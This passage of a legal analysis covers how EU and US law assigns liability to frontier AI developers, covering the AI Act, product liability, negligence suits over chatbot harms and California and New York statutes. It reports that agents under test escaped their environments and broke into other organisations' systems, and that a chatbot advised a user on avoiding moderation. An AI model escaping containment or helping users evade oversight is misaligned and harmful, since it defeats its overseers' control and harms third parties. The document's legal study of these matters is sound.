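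Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations), and the Commission can add other models. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce risks at EU level. These risks include large-scale harm from chemical, biological or nuclear material, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, models that escape human control and violations of fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The developer must also record serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it against attackers.

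Most of these duties begin when the developer puts the model on the market, and the developer must test the model whether or not anyone complains. The developer may have to notify the Commission earlier, because notification is due within two weeks of passing the computing threshold or learning that the model will pass it, which may happen during training.

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not. Companies that did not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

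The code's chapter on safety and security sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. A signatory first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards required at each one. For each model, it then identifies possible risks, always including four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It gathers evidence about the model's behaviour, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its framework, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold back the release. By the time of release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The main weakness is that each company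 sets its own risk levels, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions about releasing them.

Unlike testing, incident reporting depends on what the company knows. The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was, or may well have been, involved in a serious incident. The signatory has two days to send a first report if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or an attack by the model. It has ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If an agent broke into another company's systems, the signatory would therefore normally have five days to send a first report.

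A company could delay such reports by avoiding learning of incidents. The code partly prevents this because signatories also commit to looking for incidents, for example in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to making it easy for users and deployers to report them. This proactive duty to search is a useful addition to the notice-triggered duty to report, and it is reasonable because it covers the places where incidents usually come to light.

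### Enforcement and the research exemption

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and request changes. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

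Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. This is correct in the sense that the Office cannot itself remove a model. Scannell is also right that fines are its strongest means of pressure, and he adds that restricting a model might achieve little if people could still get it online.

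A developer's state of mind matters only for fines. The Commission can impose one only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it need not show that the developer knew of any harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers in earnest. Over the summer, agents that each company was testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). In October it sent them formal requests for information. The Commission's requests to developers cover the security of test environments, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

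Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wants to know whether the agents broke into any organisation based in the EU.

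It may have difficulty showing that the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market or into service. The agents escaped during tests, and OpenAI had not released the models involved in its incident, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover what happened.

One answer is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves a controlled environment. But the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition describes a planned trial, and these agents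 left without anyone intending it.

The companies may also have put the models into service by using them internally. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests of this kind, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, similarly argues that the Act can apply once a company releases a system to its own staff. The preamble gives this some support, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On this reading, the Act would probably cover a model that writes a company's production code every day, but the case for covering a model that staff are only evaluating is weaker.

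People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested to Bloomberg a third route, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both companies already have advanced models on the market, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission could therefore examine how the companies assess and contain risks generally, and use the escapes as evidence. This may be its safest argument because the Commission would not have to prove that a private test was a market release, although it would still have to connect the tests to a model the Act covers.

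Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks that deciding case by case leaves too much uncertainty. If the exemption covers escaped models, he says, legislators will have to update the Act, because the danger begins when the technology exists, before the public can use it. His point also applies to the theft of a model that could help people make biological weapons. On the broad reading of the exemption, the Act's proactive duties apply before anyone is harmed but only after a model is released, so a model could be stolen before they take effect.

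### The withdrawn directive and the new one

The AI Act does not give injured people a right to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for them to sue under national laws that require fault. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, that the breach probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed the link between the breach and the output, which is often the hardest part to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and later withdrew the proposal. Claimants now depend on the ordinary fault rules of each member state.

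The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike its 1985 predecessor, it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they were not at fault. A developer whose model is a component of someone else's product can be liable as the manufacturer of that component. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

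A manufacturer has a defence to liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it put the product on the market or while the product was still under its control. The test is objective. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the 1985 directive, the Court of Justice held that the test depends on the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the manufacturer itself knew and whatever was usual in its industry. But the knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General in that case gave the example of findings published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not fairly have been expected to read.

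The defence therefore fails if a known testing method would have exposed the defect, even if the developer never tested its model. It also fails if outside researchers have already published the problem, even if nobody at the company read the paper.

Courts have also refused the defence where a manufacturer knew of a type of danger but could not tell which individual products had it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in 1995 for a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack, and an English court did so in 2001 for blood infected with hepatitis C. Developers know that people can trick their models into giving dangerous help, even though they can't predict each successful trick, so by analogy they would struggle to argue that a new trick was undiscoverable. General awareness of the danger could therefore defeat a developer's defence, although it counts for almost nothing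 under the notice rules for hosts.

The defence is probably most useful for a kind of behaviour nobody had seen before. Even then, a developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps control of it after release, so the developer may have to take account of later discoveries. Member states can exclude the defence, subject to conditions in the new Directive. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products under the old one.

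The Directive would help few of the victims in the four test harms. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses the property only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the victim uses the data for work at all. Only individuals can claim, so the company whose systems an agent broke into cannot. The photographer cannot use the Directive for copyright infringement. A man whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal cannot claim for damage to his reputation. If the accusation made him ill, he would still face an obstacle, because the preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product.

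People injured by a weapon that someone built with a model's help have the best claim, since the Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the damage. They would still have to prove that the model was defective and that its help made a difference. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Whether Article 55 of the AI Act contains such requirements is unsettled. If it does, skipping the risk assessment could both expose a developer to a fine from the Commission and make it easier for victims to prove their case.

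## Negligence: liability for what a developer should have known

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's product directive, so an American injured by an AI model will usually sue under state tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for an injury. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only part of tort law that clearly applies to AI developers, because courts have yet to settle whether software counts as a product. A victim can sue for negligence without first notifying the developer, and no regulator has to check the developer in advance. A court can hold a developer liable for a danger the developer didn't know about but should have discovered.

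### What an injured person has to prove

The law professor Bryan Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by taking too little care, and that the breach caused her an injury of a kind that negligence law compensates.

Duty is usually easy to establish, because modern courts hold that everyone must avoid creating unreasonable risks to others. The main exception is harm by a third person: there is generally no duty to stop a stranger from attacking someone else, unless, for example, you have custody of the attacker or made the danger worse.

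Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable. Only the general nature of the injury has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. Choi therefore gives little weight to the argument that a model's unpredictable behaviour breaks the causal link between its developer and the injury, since releasing such a model without proper controls is itself the careless act. He thinks a developer has a better argument when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently.

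Two of the four test harms mostly fall under other law, since the photographer relies on copyright and the falsely accused man on defamation. The company whose systems an agent broke into can sue in negligence, but it may have lost only money, and courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. Choi notes that courts have been more willing to allow such claims after data breaches, which are a fairly close parallel.

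Victims of a weapon built with a model's help have suffered the kind of injury that negligence law covers, but the developer will blame the person who used the weapon. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts now tend to accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have publicly warned about this kind of misuse for years. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point, according to Ramakrishnan. A company that publishes such a finding can hardly call the danger unforeseeable. Even so, some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse, so the outcome could vary by state.

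### How much care is reasonable

To decide whether a precaution was reasonable, courts consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how burdensome the precaution was, according to the AI policy newsletter fathomai. Judge Learned Hand expressed these factors as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The man in charge of a barge had been ashore for 21 hours when it broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). By that test, the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours.

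Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its model that criminals could exploit, and fixing it would cost $4 million. Without the fix, there is a 20% chance of an attack that would cost other people $500 million. The expected harm (P × L) is $100 million, far more than the cost of the fix (B), so releasing the model without the fix would be negligent. If the only fix cost $150 million, the developer could leave the flaw in place and would owe the victims nothing.

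The formula is much less useful for catastrophes. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would eliminate a one-in-100,000 chance of it, the safeguard is worth up to $10 million. If the chance is one in 1,000, the safeguard is worth up to $1 billion. No one can measure such a probability well enough to choose between these figures. Judges also rarely ask juries to do this arithmetic, so in practice the formula describes what to consider but doesn't determine the outcome.

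A developer might argue that it did as much as its competitors. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not yet supply them. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Courts usually treat common practice as good evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find that an entire industry was careless.

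This partly answers Goldman's objection to *Walters* that OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which courts judge it. Walters could have relied on *The T.J. Hooper* if he had produced an expert who named an inexpensive safeguard that no company used. Falling behind the industry is a more serious problem for a developer, because courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

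Choi argues that a reasonable AI engineer must know the techniques in common use but need not apply cutting-edge research that is not yet well established. The EU directive is stricter on developers because its defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere.

### A duty to test and to keep watching

Negligence law in effect requires testing, because ignorance is no defence when a careful developer would have found the danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a suit by a worker who had developed fatal lung disease from asbestos insulation, an American appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field, keep up with the science, and test its own product. The asbestos companies could not defend themselves by saying they had never studied how the dust affected the workers who installed their insulation.

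Hand's formula also applies to the decision to test. Suppose the developer in the example above does not know whether its model has the flaw and thinks the chance is 5%. A test that would settle the question costs $1 million. If the test finds the flaw, the developer spends $4 million on the fix and prevents an expected loss of $100 million, a gain of $96 million. The expected gain from testing is 5% of that, or $4.8 million, so a careful developer would pay for the test even though it would probably find nothing.

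A claimant still has to show that the test the developer failed to run would have made a difference. If the flaw appears only after hundreds of messages in a conversation, and the standard tests of the time used short exchanges, the developer can argue that it would have released the same model even if it had run those tests. The claimant would then have to prove that a careful developer would have run longer ones.

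The duty continues after release, but it is weaker. The 1998 products volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, says a seller may have to warn customers about a danger discovered after the sale. Much depends on whether the seller can identify and reach them. The volume regards constant monitoring of products in use as usually too burdensome to require, but a seller with reason to suspect a serious new risk may have to investigate.

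That reasoning suits a company that has sold a million ladders. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can reach every user by changing the model, and can use software to review its logs. Its burden is much smaller than the ladder company's, so a court could reasonably expect it to keep monitoring the model after release. The reasoning still fits a model with published weights, which makes testing before release more important.

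### What chatbot makers allegedly knew

According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), people had filed more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies by early September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harm to or by chatbot users. That count excludes a large group of suits filed that month. No jury verdict has yet settled what reasonable care requires of a chatbot maker, so the suits mainly show what claimants think a company should have known and how the companies respond.

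Megan Garcia brought the first prominent lawsuit of this kind in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after becoming attached to a role-playing chatbot made by Character.AI. She alleged that the company had programmed its bots to pose as real people, including a psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that it knew this was dangerous. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida said the company had not explained why text assembled by a language model is speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). She also declined to dismiss Google from the case. Former Google engineers had founded Character.AI.

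Conway let the negligence claim proceed because the developers had allegedly known of the risks and had created a foreseeable danger by releasing the product to the public, fathomai reports. A notice rule requires much more specific knowledge. Garcia did not need to show that anyone at Character.AI knew about her son, only that the company could foresee harm to users like him. No jury heard the evidence, because the companies reportedly agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues had noted in 2024 that courts develop new rules slowly because most viable tort claims settle before judgment.

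In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine alleged that the company had failed both to test its model adequately and to act on what its own systems had found. Adam, who was 16, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before his death. His parents alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. They also alleged that its moderation software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use by bypassing the safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

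The flags raise the question Judge Seeborg faced in *Bouck*, whether a company knows what only its software has detected. The answer matters less in a negligence case because, even if no employee saw the 377 flags, a jury can find that a careful company would have had someone review them. By early 2026, a California court had grouped the state suits over ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until a single judge could take charge, which delayed any ruling on these arguments.

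Another pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT allegedly told him that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His estate alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to flatter and validate its users. The claimants' law firm, Hagens Berman, says the company knowingly bypassed safety limits before releasing the model. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause his estate's case because his mother's estate had filed a similar one in state court.

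In April 2026 Seeborg, who also presided over this case, refused. According to the Daily Journal, one of his reasons was that liability for failing to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. So a company that had studied only suicide might have known, or had reason to know, much less about the danger to a user's family. The same reasoning helps later claimants, because each published case makes the next one of its kind easier to foresee.

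Newer claims go beyond violence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it failed to warn users of dangers while marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children.

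### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at her former school, and then killed herself. News reports soon revealed that OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she described scenarios involving gun violence, and had banned it without telling the police.

The central facts are not in dispute. OpenAI has admitted banning the account (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026), and its holder got round the ban by opening a second one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting law enforcement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that staff had debated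 calling the police and decided against it. Who made that decision remains unproven. British Columbia, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026).

Families of the victims filed the first suits against OpenAI in California in April 2026, alleging a "conscious decision not to warn authorities" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). Their lawyers filed 30 more on 2 September (*Guardian* report reproduced by the law firm Edelson, 2026), and British Columbia sued on 21 September. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. The province is also seeking a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead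 to violence.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In a motion that became public on 7 December, it also argued that it had no duty to alert the police. It denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, such a danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

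OpenAI's position has some force if the claim is only that it stayed silent. A chatbot company does not treat its users. A therapist who has talked with one patient for months can judge a threat far better than a reviewer reading chat logs, many of which come from people writing fiction. Public accounts of the flagged conversations describe violent scenarios but mention no named target. If companies had to report every such conversation, the police would receive many false alarms and users would lose much of their privacy.

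People generally have no duty to stop a stranger's crime, but the claimants can argue for two exceptions. First, they can argue that ChatGPT made the danger worse, so OpenAI owed an ordinary duty of care. *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. Second, they can argue that OpenAI had taken on the task of warning people. A person who voluntarily takes on a protective role can acquire a duty to perform it carefully, and NPR (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's stated policy is to notify the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the company could answer that its staff followed the policy and judged the risk neither imminent nor credible.

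The parties also dispute causation. The claimants must persuade a jury that a police report in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack eight months later. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about ChatGPT's newer versions and said she would switch to another company's model. If so, the chatbot contributed little in the final months, but that doesn't rebut the claim about the police report. Judge Jacqueline Corley had not ruled on either motion by early December.

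In the Canadian case, OpenAI cannot say that it knew nothing, because its own monitoring worked. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned in a different suit, brought by the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. As in the copyright suit against Anthropic, but in a more serious setting, the Canadian claimants' best evidence is that the company looked. Negligence law reduces the unfairness to companies that monitor, since a company that never looked can also be liable if it should have. But a claimant against such a company would need expert evidence to prove what a proper review would have found, whereas the Tumbler Ridge families can point to the ban.

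### Negligence or strict liability

Some scholars think negligence is the wrong test. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity and hold developers liable for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still cause a disaster that no one could have predicted or prevented. Under negligence, the victims would receive nothing. Courts in negligence cases also tend to examine particular precautions and seldom consider whether the developer should have released the model at all. A developer that expected to be liable regardless of its precautions would have to weigh that question itself.

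Ramakrishnan replies that developers collect only part of the value their models create. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm, and would earn its developer $1 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose money by releasing the model and so would withhold it, although releasing it would leave society $8 billion better off. Under negligence, the developer would release it and pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. But developers also avoid paying for some of the harm they cause, because many victims will never trace their injury to a model and a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets. This encourages developers to release too much, and no one knows whether this effect is larger than the first. For a model whose main danger is a catastrophe, the uncompensated harm seems likely to matter more.

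Choi raises a different objection to strict liability. Its supporters say it makes the party with the best information use that information to prevent harm, but he argues that it is only a penalty if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost. This is a good reply to the claim that strict liability produces safer models, but not to Weil's point about release, because a developer that can't make a model safe can still delay releasing it. Choi concedes this point when he says that critics who think AI is not ready for the public should prefer strict liability. He also observes that courts have moved away from strict liability over time, even for defective products, partly because they regard fault as fairer.

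Choi would have courts judge the people who design, build, test and maintain AI systems. He objects to rules that focus on the system, such as product liability or the AI Act's computing threshold, because they let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm. *Operational Agency* takes nearly the opposite approach and would let courts treat a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. The two approaches could work together, since a missing filter is evidence that somebody decided not to build one.

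The standard of care is the more doubtful part of Choi's proposal. Because experts still disagree about how to build AI safely, he thinks the rule for doctors and lawyers may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care. Under that rule, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice, even one that only a minority follows. This would largely abandon *The T.J. Hooper*, which held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios even though radios were not yet customary. Medicine has many thousands of independent practitioners, while only a few frontier companies compete to release models quickly, and a safety test that none of them runs would never become customary. Choi answers that the rule would force experts to describe the industry's customs in court, and that juries could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. Both are useful, but neither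 would have made the tug owners liable.

Negligence has a wider reach than the alternatives. Product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it may not cover a model that escapes during internal testing, a stolen model or many releases of open weights. Negligence covers all of these if the developer was careless. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, EU lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to research. An American court has no research exemption to interpret, so it would ask whether the companies had contained their tests with reasonable care.

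### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan accepts that existing negligence law has gaps. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, his parents will probably be able to find evidence that the developer was careless, but finding it will take costly experts and access to company documents. The expense and uncertainty reduce what they can get in a settlement and may stop them from suing. Sometimes the developer owes no duty at all. If a negligently built sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child who suffers severe distress, the harm is financial or emotional, and negligence law compensates such harm only in narrow circumstances.

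He proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule for the first problem. A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to the jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Courts already allow something similar for accidents that rarely happen without negligence, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. The jury could infer carelessness but would not have to, and the developer could present evidence of its testing. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

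He offers several definitions of a malfunction. The behaviour might be something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or it might violate clear public expectations of safety or contradict the developer's own intentions for the model. A company could protect itself under the last definition by leaving its intentions vague, so he would also count intentions that it was negligent not to have. For the second problem, he would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

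Both changes would help the company whose systems an agent broke into. Hacking is a crime when a person does it, so the break-in itself would be enough to reach a jury, and the extended duty would cover purely financial losses. Misuse fits the rule less well. If a user openly asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it, a human who gave the same help and understood its purpose would have committed a crime. But if the user tricks the model with a story about vaccine research, a human expert deceived in the same way might have committed no crime. The victims would then have to argue that the public expects a model to be harder to fool, or go back to proving that the developer should have tested for the trick.

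The rule also increases the risk that juries will judge with hindsight. Fathomai raises concerns about jurors having to decide, perhaps ten years later, whether a company chose the right tests in a new and messy field. Because the claimant needs no expert, jurors might treat any shocking transcript as proof of carelessness. Developers could limit this risk by keeping good records of what they tested and why, but those records would not protect a developer if they showed that it found the danger and released the model anyway.

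Even the strong version stops short of what Weil wants, because a developer that proves it took reasonable care still pays nothing. The two rules would usually lead to the same result when a company has been careless. They differ when no reasonable test would have predicted a disaster, so the choice between them depends on how common one thinks such disasters will be.

Under strict liability or the malfunction rule, the claimant must still connect her injury to a particular model. The Tumbler Ridge families can do so because OpenAI kept the conversations, and on 3 December Corley refused to let the company keep the quoted passages under seal, apart from narrow redactions. If the attacker had used a downloaded model on her own computer, the families might never have learned which model it was.

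## US state laws and duty-of-care bills

In a negligence case, a jury decides how much care a developer owed only after someone has been hurt, but legislators can set the standard beforehand. State and federal lawmakers have tried to do so for frontier developers since 2024, and much of the effect of their bills depends on a few words about what the developer knew or should have known.

Suppose a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and its developer never tested for this. A duty to reduce "known" risks would not require the developer to act. A duty to reduce "foreseeable" risks, or to take "reasonable care", probably would, because AI companies have warned about this danger for years and a careful developer would have tested for it. If the law punishes only "reckless" developers, a claimant usually has to prove that the developer was aware of a serious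 risk and went ahead anyway, so not having tested could help the developer's defense. Under strict liability, the developer would be liable for any resulting harm regardless of what it knew.

### SB 1047 and reasonable care

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to take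 reasonable care to install safeguards, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe. Wiener changed this to "reasonable care" in August 2024, after criticism from the industry, including Anthropic. Nobody can honestly vouch for the safety of a frontier model, whereas reasonable care is a standard for the developer's effort and has more than a century of case law behind it. The final bill also listed what a court should consider in judging that effort, including how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks and how its safety protocol compared with those of similar companies. A developer that had never tested for the virus could not have used that as an excuse, because the missing test would have been evidence against it.

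The developer would have had to report an incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The second trigger resembles red-flag knowledge, and it would have prevented a developer from delaying its report until it was certain.

Only the attorney general could have enforced these duties. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. But the attorney general could seek a penalty for breach of the safety duties only if the breach had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This condition, another concession from August, brought the bill closer to negligence law with the state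 as the claimant, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to order a company to comply.

Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought these demands were modest for companies that said their own products might be catastrophic. OpenAI objected that Congress should set such rules, not one state. Others feared that the bill would discourage developers from publishing model weights, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might turn out to be equally dangerous.

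That objection has some merit, but exactly a year later Newsom signed a law that uses the same computing threshold. More importantly, the law, unlike the earlier bill, contains no duty of care.

### What California and New York enacted

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in California on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses, how it protects its model weights and how it identifies and responds to serious incidents. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal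 use of its models. The law therefore covers some of the dangers that arise before a model is released.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control. In this definition, "foreseeable" affects only what the company must write about, although the word usually widens a duty to cover dangers a company has not noticed. A developer could discover a foreseeable risk, describe it accurately, follow its own weak framework and release the model without violating the Act.

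The reporting duty begins when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident". The developer then has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft of the weights or loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. If an agent broke into another company's computers but injured no one, the incident might not meet this definition.

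Not knowing about a problem therefore helps a developer avoid reporting duties, but it helps much less with the Act's other duties. The developer must publish its assessments whether or not anything has gone wrong, and a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law unless it was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top bracket. Victims of an accident cannot sue under the Act, but they can still bring ordinary tort claims and may use the published framework as evidence of what the company promised to do.

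Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Supporters valued its protection for employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source of information independent of the company's management. Business groups complained that states were each writing their own rules. A stronger criticism is that SB 53 assumes a developer's published plan will be good enough once outsiders can read it. Embarrassment may lead a developer to improve a bad plan, but officials have no power to reject it.

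New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53 by barring large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general will enforce the Act, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

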